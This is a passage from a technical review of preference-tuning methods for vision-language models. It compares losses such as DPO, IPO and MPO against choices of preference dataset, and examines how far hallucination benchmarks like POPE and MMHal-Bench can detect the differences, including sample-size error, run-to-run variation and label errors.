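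The LLaVA-Bench gap between DPO and IPO is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The same paper lists what appears to be the same DPO run at 78.05 elsewhere, and it gives the untuned model 78.96 in one table and 80.85 in the others. The untuned model's two scores differ by 1.89 points, half the gap between DPO and IPO.

### Mixed Preference Optimization

Wang and colleagues wanted to improve multi-step reasoning about images. They started from InternVL2-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, the model scored slightly lower when it reasoned step by step (56.8) than when it answered directly (58.3).

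The paper that introduced the MMPR dataset also introduced a loss, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the results. MMPR has about 3 million preference pairs. For questions with a known answer, InternVL2 models wrote several solutions, and a correct one became the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. For open-ended questions, the chosen answer was a response the model wrote. The rejected answer kept the first half of that response, and the model wrote the rest without seeing the image.

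The loss, Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), adds three parts together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_q + \mathcal{L}_g.$$

**The preference loss** $\mathcal{L}_p$ is ordinary DPO.

**The quality loss** $\mathcal{L}_q$ comes from binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which scores each answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_q = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-\delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta - r(y_l)\big).$$

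Here $r$ is the same score as in KTO, and $\delta$ is a running average of past scores. The loss trains the model to score chosen answers above this average and rejected answers below it. Like KTO, BCO compares each answer separately with a moving reference point, but its gradient doesn't fade for answers that are badly wrong.

**The generation loss** $\mathcal{L}_g = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w)/|y_w|$ is imitation of the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens.

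Wang and colleagues added the imitation term to address a weakness shared by all functions of $M$. When they trained with DPO alone, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, and the model began to repeat itself. The DPO model produced gibberish or repetition and no readable final answer in 16.4% of its responses. The share was 0.4% with an imitation term added to DPO and 0.3% with MPO.

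Trained on MMPR with the MPO loss, the model scored 67.0 on MathVista, 8.7 points above its original direct-answer score. Fine-tuning on MMPR's chosen answers, with no preference loss, gave a score of 64.2. DPO with an imitation term, on the same data, gave 66.4. On this benchmark, then, about two-thirds of the gain came from imitating good answers, and the BCO part of the loss added 0.6 points.

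The preference losses play a bigger role on M3CoT, a set of reasoning questions from several school subjects. The untuned model scored 59.3, the model trained to imitate MMPR's chosen answers scored 67.8, and the model trained with MPO scored 79.2. Imitation achieved less than half of MPO's improvement, but these runs can't separate the effect of the formula from that of the rejected answers, which imitation never uses.

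Wang and colleagues also compared three combined losses on all of MMPR. In the table, a plus sign marks a loss with the imitation term added. CRPE is a benchmark for hallucination about relations between objects, and MathVision is a harder set of math problems.

| | Untuned | DPO+ | BCO+ | MPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| M3CoT | 59.3 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 79.2 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
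| MathVision | 20.4 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 25.7 |
| MM-Vet | 54.2 | 58.3 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 73.2 | 74.1 | 78.6 | 76.7 |
| POPE | 86.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| CRPE | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| MMHal-Bench | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

They concluded that MPO was the best overall, and its average score is narrowly the highest. Excluding MMHal-Bench, which uses a different scale, the averages are 61.0 for the untuned model, 66.5 for DPO+, 66.1 for BCO+ and 66.9 for MPO. MPO's lead over DPO+ comes mainly from LLaVA-Bench and MathVision, while DPO+ is ahead on M3CoT and MM-Vet. Once a loss includes both a preference part and an imitation part, the choice of preference part seems to make little difference to the average, though it can still change the score on a single benchmark by several points.

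### Ten losses on one reasoning dataset

The broadest comparison in the same paper covers ten losses, this time on preference pairs that Wang and colleagues built from M3CoT's own training questions. They matched the training data to the test because a mismatch would add variation unrelated to the loss. They scored every model separately on direct and step-by-step answers, and for five of the losses they also trained a version with the imitation term.

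| Loss | How it differs from DPO | Direct | Step by step | With imitation: direct | With imitation: step by step |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | | 75.8 | 72.7 | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| RSO | Hinge function of the margin, as in SLiC | 74.2 | 74.3 | | |
| IPO | Squared distance from a target | 72.8 | 73.1 | | |
| cDPO | Assumes that some labels are wrong | 76.2 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| Robust DPO | Corrects for wrong labels in another way | 75.1 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 78.0 |
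| BCO | Scores answers singly | 78.1 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| SPPO | Gives each answer a fixed target score | 66.2 | 67.4 | | |
| AOT | Compares whole distributions of scores | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| TR-DPO | Updates the reference policy during training | 75.9 | 66.8 | | |
| ORPO | No reference policy, imitation built in | | | 66.6 | 73.9 |

The untuned model scored 59.3 when answering directly and 57.0 when answering step by step. It scored 65.7 and 68.5 after training only to imitate the chosen answers, and 77.7 and 79.1 after training with MPO.

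DPO, RSO, IPO, cDPO and robust DPO are all functions of the same margin. Their scores span 3.4 points on direct answers and 4.1 on step-by-step answers, while the scores of all ten losses span 11.9 and 11.6. If the scores were draws from one normal distribution, going from five losses to ten would widen the range by only about a third, but here it roughly tripled. Much of the effect that the choice of loss can have therefore seems to come from losses outside this margin family, and a comparison limited to DPO, IPO and SLiC would miss it.

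TR-DPO keeps DPO's formula but moves the reference policy towards the current model every few steps. This brings the margins back towards zero and restores DPO's gradient towards full strength. The direct answers barely changed, but the step-by-step score fell by 5.9 points, more than with any change of formula within the margin family.

Adding an imitation loss to DPO raised its step-by-step score by 6.2 points. This counts as a large effect of the objective because the preference pairs stayed the same, but the repetition problem could explain all of it. If the 16.4% of responses without a readable answer came from this test, as the paper's examples suggest, DPO alone would have matched that score by answering about four in ten of those questions correctly.

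Adding the imitation term raised the step-by-step score by 6.2 points for DPO, 3.8 for robust DPO and 2.0 for AOT, but it did not help BCO and lowered cDPO's score by 2.6. Wang and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the term significantly improves step-by-step performance over each loss without it. Adding only BCO to DPO raised the step-by-step score from 72.7 to 78.5, adding only imitation raised it to 78.9, and adding both raised it to 79.1. Either addition alone gives most of the combined gain, so an ablation that removed only one of them from MPO would make the removed term look almost useless.

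The weak results for SPPO and ORPO should be interpreted with more caution. Wang and colleagues used one learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$, for all ten losses and took the other settings from the paper that introduced each loss. In a separate test, a learning rate ten times lower gave only a moderate improvement, and one ten times higher caused a drastic drop. A loss that works best at a different learning rate would therefore score poorly in this table even if its formula were good. Wang and colleagues took ORPO's and TR-DPO's scores as signs that a frozen reference policy is important for reasoning. TR-DPO's result supports that more directly, since ORPO differs from DPO in several ways.

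Neither this comparison nor Apple's includes KTO or SimPO. BCO, the closest tested loss to KTO, had the highest direct score of the ten losses and did not need an imitation term. But KTO learns less from answers the model badly misjudges, which could matter on reasoning data, where a model may assign low probability to many correct solutions.

### Imitation against DPO on a small dataset

In *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models*, Li, Lin and Pei (2024) compared several ways of using one small set of rated answers. They took 5,084 questions about images, roughly half of them on scientific graphs, and had LLaVA-1.5-13B answer each one four times. Google's Gemini Pro then rated the answers on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness.

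DPO used pairs that matched the highest-rated answer with one that scored at least two points lower. Rejection sampling fine-tuned the model on the highest-rated answers alone. SteerLM put the ratings into the prompt and fine-tuned on the answers, so that a user could later ask for a highly rated one. Another model was fine-tuned on answers written by Gemini.

| | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MM-Bench |
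|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untuned | 36.3 | 73.1 | 85.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation of Gemini's answers | 36.5 | 63.7 | 85.0 | 65.4 |
| SteerLM | 35.2 | 67.0 | 87.8 | 65.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 38.0 | 70.6 | 88.3 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 41.2 | 79.1 | 87.0 | 66.8 |

The study tested no preference loss other than DPO, so it can't show whether DPO beats IPO or KTO. It does show that the gap between DPO and imitation can be large, and that which one scores higher depends on the benchmark. DPO beat rejection sampling, the imitation method, by 8.5 points on LLaVA-Bench and 3.2 on MM-Vet, but trailed it by 1.3 on POPE and 0.8 on MM-Bench, a multiple-choice test of visual knowledge and reasoning.

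The LLaVA-Bench lead probably overstates DPO's advantage. Li, Lin and Pei chose DPO's $\beta$ and learning rate using LLaVA-Bench scores, but for the imitation methods they reused the settings from LLaVA-1.5's original instruction tuning. They did not use MM-Vet to choose settings, so DPO's lead there is better evidence.

The same table contains a small test of the data. Rejection sampling and imitation of Gemini's answers use the same loss, questions and training settings, but differ in which model wrote the answers. Training on the model's own best answers instead of Gemini's raised LLaVA-Bench by 6.9 points, POPE by 3.3, MM-Bench by 2.2 and MM-Vet by 1.5. This change of data had a larger effect than changing the loss from imitation to DPO on POPE and MM-Bench, but a smaller one on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet.

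## Changing the dataset while the loss stays fixed

In a second experiment, Amirloo and colleagues kept DPO and changed the data. They used LLaVA 1.6-7B and the same benchmarks in both experiments, so the spread across datasets can be compared directly with the spread across losses.

### Three datasets at two sizes

The team trained on VLFeedback, POVID and a later, larger release of RLHF-V. They first trained on each full dataset, then on a random sample of 5,000 examples from each.

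| | Untuned | VLFeedback, 80k | POVID, 17k | RLHF-V, 5.7k | VLFeedback, 5k | POVID, 5k | RLHF-V, 5k |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| POPE | 86.40 | 81.84 | 88.09 | 83.86 | 86.31 | 88.18 | 84.39 |
| MMHal-Bench | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.16 | 3.15 | 2.92 | 2.93 | 3.25 |
| MMHal-V | 2.75 | 2.99 | 3.07 | 3.26 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 3.35 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 80.85 | 90.55 | 78.05 | 70.58 | 83.10 | 81.89 | 72.09 |
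| MM-Vet | 43.94 | 43.85 | 40.60 | 37.16 | 43.21 | 43.39 | 39.72 |
| TextVQA | 64.85 | 62.93 | 64.56 | 64.75 | 65.06 | 64.90 | 64.85 |
| GQA | 64.23 | 62.54 | 64.12 | 62.89 | 64.09 | 64.34 | 63.35 |
| Object recall | 68.13 | 66.67 | 73.48 | 64.26 | 68.03 | 71.80 | 64.68 |

No dataset was best on every benchmark. Training on the full VLFeedback set raised the LLaVA-Bench score by almost 10 points, past the 88.35 of the untuned 34-billion-parameter model in the same family, but lowered the POPE score by 4.6 points. POVID gave the best POPE and recall scores. RLHF-V did best on MMHal-V and worst on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet.

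Cutting VLFeedback to 5,000 examples removed most of its distinctive effects. Its gain on LLaVA-Bench shrank from 9.7 points to 2.3, and its drop on POPE shrank from 4.6 points to 0.1. RLHF-V lost few examples, and its large drop on LLaVA-Bench remained.

The same data can help one starting model and hurt another. All six runs ended below the untuned model on MM-Vet, but when Zhou and colleagues compared these datasets on the weaker LLaVA-1.5, without equalising size, every dataset improved the MM-Vet score. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the preference pairs lack the specialised knowledge a stronger model would need to improve on this test.

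### What still differs at equal size

Making the datasets the same size removes the difference in the number of distinct pairs and much of the difference in training length. In the range of settings Amirloo and colleagues searched, a run on 80,000 pairs takes at least 5,000 updates, while a run on 5,000 pairs takes at most about 2,200. Training length can still vary sevenfold between runs on 5,000 pairs, because the best settings may differ from one dataset to another.

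The prompts still differ. VLFeedback draws on nine datasets with varied images. POVID's prompts all come from LLaVA 1.6's instruction-tuning data. RLHF-V began with prompts from a third source and later added others.

The answers also come from different sources. In VLFeedback, about 37% came from GPT-4V and 35% from LLaVA-1.5 models. LLaVA 1.6 had already been trained on POVID's chosen answers, whereas many of RLHF-V's came from a different model, Muffin. The preference labels come from GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback, GPT-4V's deliberate errors in POVID and human corrections in RLHF-V. Any of these differences could cause a gap in results between two of the datasets. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one part of the preference pair at a time, and the same team ran such experiments on VLFeedback.

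One of the team's reinforcement-learning runs suggests that prompts and images account for much of a dataset's effect. They trained a reward model on VLFeedback, then used it to run PPO on POVID's prompts and images, so the tuned model never saw POVID's answers. It scored 87.54 on POPE and 40.51 on MM-Vet, close to the 88.09 and 40.60 from DPO on the full POVID pairs. Object recall was lower, at 67.19 with PPO against 73.48 with DPO.

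The datasets' labels can even conflict. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and measured how often they picked the chosen answer in held-out pairs, where guessing would score 50%. A reward model built on LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained on POVID was right on 99% of POVID's pairs but 24% of RLHF-V's. One trained on RLHF-V was right on 86% of RLHF-V's pairs but 12% of POVID's.

They suspect the reward models learned to spot which answer someone had edited. The edited answer is the rejected one in POVID but the chosen one in RLHF-V, so a model that learned this cue from one dataset would fail badly on the other.

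This is a plausible reason why data could matter more than the choice between DPO, IPO and SLiC. The three losses initially move the model in the same direction, but two datasets can push it in different directions from the first step, and here possibly in partly opposite ones. The evidence is indirect because a reward model that scores answers may not learn the same cues as a model that DPO has tuned to write them.

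### The spreads side by side

There are three datasets and three losses, so neither spread is wider just because it covers more options.

| | Datasets, full size | Datasets, 5,000 pairs | VLFeedback and POVID only, 5,000 pairs | Losses, full POVID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| POPE | 6.25 | 3.79 | 1.87 | 0.66 |
| MMHal-Bench | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| MMHal-V | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 19.97 | 11.01 | 1.21 | 3.71 |
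| MM-Vet | 6.69 | 3.67 | 0.18 | 3.39 |
| TextVQA | 1.82 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| GQA | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Object recall | 9.22 | 7.12 | 3.77 | 4.51 |

When the datasets are used at full size, the spread in scores is larger across datasets than across losses on all eight measures. It is more than nine times as large on POPE and more than five times as large on LLaVA-Bench. At equal size, the spread across datasets is still larger on every measure except TextVQA, but the ratios fall to about six on POPE and three on LLaVA-Bench. On MM-Vet the two spreads are nearly the same, at 3.67 across datasets and 3.39 across losses.

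Making the datasets the same size doesn't always narrow the gap in scores between them. On both versions of MMHal-Bench the gap widened, because training on POVID gave lower scores with fewer pairs while training on RLHF-V gave slightly higher ones.

Most of the support that the equal-size result appears to give the claim that data matter more depends on RLHF-V. Without that dataset, the spread across datasets drops from 11.01 to 1.21 on LLaVA-Bench and from 3.67 to 0.18 on MM-Vet, both well below the spread across losses. POPE is the only measure on which the two remaining datasets differ by more than the three losses do. Dropping VLFeedback or POVID instead would leave spreads of at least 9.8 points on LLaVA-Bench and 3.5 on MM-Vet.

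Three options tend to spread wider than two, so comparing the spread across three losses with the gap between two datasets tends to understate the relative effect of the data. The average gap between pairs of losses is a fairer comparison, and with three losses it is always two-thirds of the spread. It is 0.44 on POPE, 2.47 on LLaVA-Bench and 2.26 on MM-Vet. By this measure the result is a tie, with the gap between VLFeedback and POVID larger on POPE, MMHal-V, GQA and recall, and the average gap between losses larger on the other four.

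Leaving RLHF-V out altogether is hard to justify. It contains careful human corrections and gave the best scores on MMHal-V at both sizes. Its low LLaVA-Bench score may reflect shorter, more cautious answers, which would also fit the fall in object recall from 68.13 to 64.68. A developer who wanted fewer hallucinations and cared little about detail might choose it.

The losses also include outliers. Without DPO, the spread across losses on LLaVA-Bench would be 0.35, and without IPO, it would be 0.91 on MM-Vet. Removing an extreme dataset while keeping the extreme losses would bias the comparison the other way.

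RLHF-V changes the kind of claim these results can support. They show that one reasonable-looking dataset can reduce helpfulness more than a poor choice among three similar losses, but they don't show that a developer's choice between VLFeedback and POVID, with 5,000 pairs of either, matters more than the choice between DPO and IPO.

The two comparisons also differ in dataset size, because Amirloo and colleagues compared the losses on all 17,000 POVID pairs and never on 5,000. Training on fewer pairs brought DPO's LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet scores close to IPO's, so the losses would probably have differed less on the smaller set. Comparing the spread between losses on the full set with the spread between equal-sized datasets therefore probably overstates the objective's effect relative to the data's. However, the losses might have differed more on VLFeedback, whose paired answers vary more in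 style.

In the RLHF-V runs, dropping 12% of the pairs, from 5,700 to 5,000, changed the MM-Vet score by 2.56 points, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these gaps.

### VaPR, POVID and SIMA

*VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada et al., 2025) later compared three kinds of data on four base models. It introduced a dataset of 30,000 preference pairs. The chosen answers were good answers from LLaVA's instruction-tuning data, and GPT-4o made the rejected ones by changing only the key words. For example, if the chosen answer is that four planes are visible, the rejected answer is the same sentence with "six" in place of "four".

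The team gave GPT-4o separate instructions for ten kinds of task, such as colour, counting and position. For colours, they also gave it a running list of recently overused replacements to avoid. Annotators, including some of the paper's authors, checked 500 pairs, with three people checking each pair, and judged that 97% of the rejected answers were wrong in the intended way.

The comparison used 10,000 VaPR pairs, the 17,000 public POVID pairs and 10,000 pairs made with SIMA. In SIMA, the model answers each question twice, once by always taking the most probable next token and once by random sampling, and then judges which answer is better. Wadhawan and colleagues made the SIMA pairs themselves from the same 10,000 questions and images as their VaPR subset. They tuned every model with DPO, using the same learning rate, $\beta$ and number of steps.

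The left part of this table shows the average over ten benchmarks, and the right part shows the spread across the three datasets on three of those benchmarks.

| Base model | Untuned | SIMA | POVID | VaPR | LLaVA-Bench spread | MM-Vet spread | POPE spread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.0 | 45.4 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
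| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.8 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.9 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

VaPR ranks first, POVID second and SIMA last on every base model. That consistency is better evidence than any single gap, since the gaps are small. VaPR's average lead over POVID is between 1.0 and 1.3 points. Wadhawan and colleagues put it at 4–5% for the LLaVA models and 2–3% for the Qwen models, but these are relative gains, so a rise from 18.0 to 20.2 on a hard benchmark counts as 12%. More than half of the lead on LLaVA-1.5-7B comes from LLaVA-Bench.

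The comparison between VaPR and SIMA is the cleaner of the two because both use the same questions, images and number of pairs, while POVID has different questions and 7,000 more pairs. The gap between VaPR and SIMA is also larger, at 1.3 to 2.1 points.

The extra pairs don't seem to be the main reason VaPR outperformed POVID. In a separate test of dataset size, 3,000 VaPR pairs produced a higher average than 17,000 POVID pairs on all four base models, though the training lengths may have differed. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 VaPR pairs added another 0.5 to 0.8 points.

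The reported number of steps is also ambiguous. Wadhawan and colleagues report 50,000 steps with batches of 32 pairs, which would mean 160 passes through a set of 10,000 pairs. If each step instead means one pair, the total is five passes, which matches what they used elsewhere. The POVID model would then have seen each of its pairs about three times, while the other models saw theirs five times.

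The biggest caveat is that the team compared its own dataset with two rivals. They chose the learning rate after a brief search for their VaPR models, then used it for all three datasets. Their POVID run on LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 44.2, while POVID's released model averaged 44.8 on the same tests. Against the released model, the lead of the 10,000 VaPR pairs falls from 1.3 points to 0.7. That comparison doesn't hold the loss fixed, because the released model also had extra training with noisy images, which may explain some of its score. Still, it suggests that POVID could have scored higher with different settings.

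### Differences in style and length

Wadhawan and colleagues attribute VaPR's lead to how closely the two answers in each pair match. If rejected answers tend to be longer or differ in style, DPO can widen the margin by learning those differences, without the model using the image. The team measured the difference in length and the number of words to add, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.

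| | VaPR | POVID | RLAIF-V |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average difference in length, tokens | 3 | 16 | 15 |
| Average number of word edits | 6 | 30 | 62 |

POVID's rejected answers are edited copies of the chosen ones, yet they are longer surprisingly often. This happens in 76% of all pairs and in 90% of pairs with short answers, where the extra length averages 10 tokens. A model could get most of POVID's pairs right by favoring the shorter answer. VaPR's rejected answers are also usually longer, but only by about one token.

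Among pairs with long answers, POVID's chosen answer is longer in 46%, by an average of 32 tokens, and its rejected answer is longer in 54%, by an average of 23. These differences nearly cancel, so a model would gain little on these pairs by simply preferring short answers. That may be why POVID raised object recall in the experiments of Amirloo and colleagues, since a model that had only learned to be brief should have mentioned fewer objects.

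The team's second piece of evidence comes from the training itself. Let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the reference policy. On average, $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ was higher for POVID than for VaPR. The chosen answers were about equally probable, so POVID's rejected answers were less likely to begin with. During training, the share of POVID pairs with a positive margin quickly reached 100%. VaPR's share rose more slowly and stayed below 100%.

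Easy pairs can be a problem because DPO weights all pairs equally at first, so pairs with obvious differences can take up much of the early training.

The explanation for SIMA is less convincing. Wadhawan and colleagues argue that because $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ was close to zero on average in SIMA, the reference policy's restraint was removed. But how strongly DPO pushes on a pair depends only on the margin, which measures the change from $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ rather than the size of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so a pair with $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = 0$ is restrained as much as any other.

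A simpler explanation is that many SIMA pairs contained almost no information. About 20% consisted of two identical answers, for which $M$ stays at zero and the gradient is exactly zero. When two answers are nearly identical, most of the gradient cancels, and the model's choice of the better one may be close to random. About 50% of SIMA pairs had a positive margin, which fits this explanation.

The comparison with POVID and SIMA can't isolate the effect of style, because those datasets differ from VaPR in other ways too. A direct test of the style explanation would be to lengthen or reword VaPR's rejected answers while keeping the same factual errors, then train again.

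Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, independently support the point about easy pairs. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on most of BPO, a dataset of 180,000 pairs, and tracked the rest in four groups ordered by difficulty. In three runs with different random seeds, rewards for the easier groups stayed above those for the harder ones throughout training. They measured difficulty partly by how far apart the two answers already were in probability, so their easy pairs resemble POVID's in the relevant way. But they used only one dataset, so their result can't show how much better another dataset would have been.

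### Small and large changes to the data

Some changes to the data had little visible effect. Wadhawan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, an open model, and made 8,000 pairs with the same instructions. They left out captioning and general reasoning, where the open model often changed one detail without updating another that depended on it. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 45.0 with these pairs and 45.5 with the GPT-4o version, a much smaller difference than the one between VaPR and SIMA.

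The study tests only one preference loss, so we can't compare the effect of switching preference losses with the effect of switching datasets. But it also fine-tunes models on VaPR's chosen answers alone, which is a very different objective from DPO. With all 30,000 examples, DPO's average was 3.4 points higher than this fine-tuning's on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 6.7 points higher on Qwen2-VL-7B. The best and worst of the three datasets differed by only 1.5 and 1.3 points on those models. On the other two base models, the gap between DPO and fine-tuning was also larger than the gap between the best and worst datasets.

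That comparison favors the objective. VaPR's chosen answers came from data that LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on, so imitating them again could teach it little. The Qwen models started out stronger and may have got worse by copying those older answers. Imitation also never uses the rejected answers, which are the part designed for VaPR. Few developers with preference pairs would choose imitation alone, so excluding it from the comparison would be as reasonable as excluding a dataset that nobody would use.

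Studies that compare datasets while keeping training fixed are also recent for text-only models. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared five open datasets under DPO and called this the first systematic analysis of its kind, although Ivison and colleagues had already used DPO to train models on 14 datasets in 2024.

Comparing datasets can give a misleadingly small spread in results, as an experiment from March 2026 shows. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) tested DPO on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can both generate images and answer questions about them. For image generation, it used three sets of 150 to 288 pairs, some matching a real picture with a generated one and others matching two generated pictures. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture fits its description, fell by 0.13 to 0.16 with every set.

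With image pairs, the DPO loss ended at 0.691, almost exactly the 0.693 at which every run begins, so the model had barely learned to tell chosen images from rejected ones. With pairs of text answers, the loss on the same model fell to 0.219. The image result therefore doesn't show that the choice of data made no difference.

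## Whether the benchmarks can detect the differences

The gaps between DPO, IPO and SLiC were under one point on POPE and under a tenth of a point on MMHal-Bench. Gaps that small can easily come from chance, which tends to produce larger gaps when a benchmark has fewer questions.

### The number of questions

Suppose a model hallucinates in a share $p$ of its answers to $n$ questions. If the questions are a random sample of those the benchmark could have included, the standard error of that share is

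$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate an endlessly long test would give. The table applies the formula to LLaVA-1.5-7B after Yang and colleagues tuned it with OPA-DPO. The last column is for the gap between two models that have similar scores and answered separate sets of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Standard error, points | Standard error of a gap, points |
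|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 96 | 45% | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Object HalBench, hallucination rate | 300 | 13% | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| AMBER, hallucination rate | 1,004 | 11.6% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| POPE, accuracy on the adversarial set | 3,000 | 82.6% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The error in POPE scores is probably somewhat larger than this, because POPE has six questions about each of 500 images, and a model that misreads an image may get several of them wrong.

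A gap between two models should be about two standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, which on MMHal-Bench means 14 points. OPA-DPO's hallucination rate there was 45% and the released RLAIF-V model's was 38%, a gap of only one standard error. On AMBER the order is reversed, with OPA-DPO at 11.6% and RLAIF-V at 16.2%, and the gap is three standard errors. MMHal-Bench would need about 2,200 questions for a 3-point gap to reach two standard errors.

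MMHal-Bench also has an average score, on a scale from 0 to 6. The averages for the three losses differ by at most 0.06, or about 6 points in total over 96 answers. Changing the rating of a single answer from 0 to 6 would produce a difference that large.

The table's last column is too pessimistic in one respect. Researchers normally give both models the same questions, and a question that trips up one model often trips up the other. If only model A hallucinates on $a$ questions and only model B on $b$, the gap is $(a-b)/n$ and its standard error is

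$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose, as a made-up example, that A hallucinates on 43 of 96 questions and B on 37. If both hallucinate on 34 of the same questions, then $a=9$ and $b=3$, and the standard error is 3.6 points, half of what it would be if the models were tested on separate questions. If the overlap is only 18, the standard error is 6.9 points, and using the same questions for both models hardly reduces it. Two models tuned from the same starting point probably share most of their errors. Yang and colleagues published only overall rates, but they also released their tuned models, so anyone could rerun the tests and count $a$ and $b$.

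### Variation between training runs

Training adds variation that a longer test can't remove. Two runs with the same loss and the same pairs normally give slightly different models, because the order of the pairs and some starting values are random. If the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of one point, this variation alone would give the gap between two losses with one run each a standard error of 1.4 points. One run per loss isn't enough to estimate how large the variation is.

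Neither Amirloo et al. nor Yang et al. reported repeated runs. Yang et al. did have every model choose its most probable next token during testing, which removes randomness from generating answers but not from training.

Five very similar runs give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Amirloo and colleagues had the model write rejected answers from noisy images, with a different amount of noise for each run. The tuned models scored 40.14, 38.76, 40.69, 40.41 and 41.38 on MM-Vet, with no clear trend. Their scores ranged over 2.6 points on MM-Vet, 2.7 on LLaVA-Bench, 1.6 on object recall and 0.16 on POPE. If all of that variation were due to chance, three runs would be expected to range over about 2 points on both MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. Scores for the three losses ranged over 3.4 and 3.7 points on those benchmarks, less than twice as much. This is only a guide, because the amount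 of noise may have had some real effect.

Scores can change even without any training. The same team reported different scores for its untuned model in two tables. Its LLaVA-Bench score was 80.85 in one and 78.96 in the other, and its MMHal-Bench score was 2.95 and 3.06, a gap nearly twice the spread between the losses. Language models grade both benchmarks, and their ratings can vary. But the TextVQA score, which isn't graded by a language model, also changed, from 64.85 to 64.22, so the test setup may have differed too.

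### Wrong labels in POPE

Amirloo and colleagues noticed that most of their models reached 86% to 88% on POPE and then stopped improving. They inspected 100 answers that the benchmark counted as wrong and found that the label was incorrect or disputable for about 20 of them. One dispute was over whether a truck counts as a car. Without such questions, a model at 88% would score just over 90%.

That check covered only answers counted as wrong, so it couldn't find questions where the model and the label made the same mistake. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled all 500 images, with two people agreeing on each label. Among questions whose official answer is "yes", 9.3% were mislabelled and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. For instance, the original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and missed people behind glass.

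This imbalance matters because preference tuning can make a model less likely to say "yes". On POPE's adversarial questions, OPA-DPO raised the share of "yes" answers that were correct from 89.1% to 95.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%. When the official answer is "yes" but the object isn't there, a model that correctly says "no" is marked wrong. Label errors may therefore account for some of the fall in accuracy.

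Neuhaus and Hein also rescored 17 models using F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The two models' scores had differed by only 1.4 points on the old labels.

Their list includes two models, each with and without MPO, the combined loss of Wang and colleagues. On the old labels, the MPO version scored 0.3 points lower at 8 billion parameters and 1.3 lower at 26 billion. On the corrected labels, it scored 0.5 and 3.1 lower. The MPO versions scored lower on both sets of labels, but the estimated effect of tuning the larger model more than doubled with the corrected ones.

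POPE scores also depend on how the questions are worded. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on POPE and then on negative versions of the same questions, with the right answers reversed. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.36, compared with 0.9996 when the original test was repeated. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "yes" to just 2.1% of the negative questions. A habit of saying "yes" or "no" may not explain all of the low correlation, because models may also find negative questions harder to understand. Still, POPE's near-perfect repeatability doesn't prove that it measures hallucination well.

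### Judges that can't see the image

MMHal-Bench's original judge reads only text. Amirloo and colleagues disagreed with this judge in 21 of 96 cases when they compared two models by hand. In one case, the model correctly counted four people and added that they were a man, a woman and two children. The reference answer gave only the number, and the judge marked the model's answer as a hallucination. In another case, the judge missed that a model had invented a side view of a backpack.

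MMHal-V replaces the judge with GPT-4o, which sees the image as well as the reference text, and leaves the questions, instructions and scoring unchanged. It reportedly matches human judgment better than the original version, but no rate of agreement was published.

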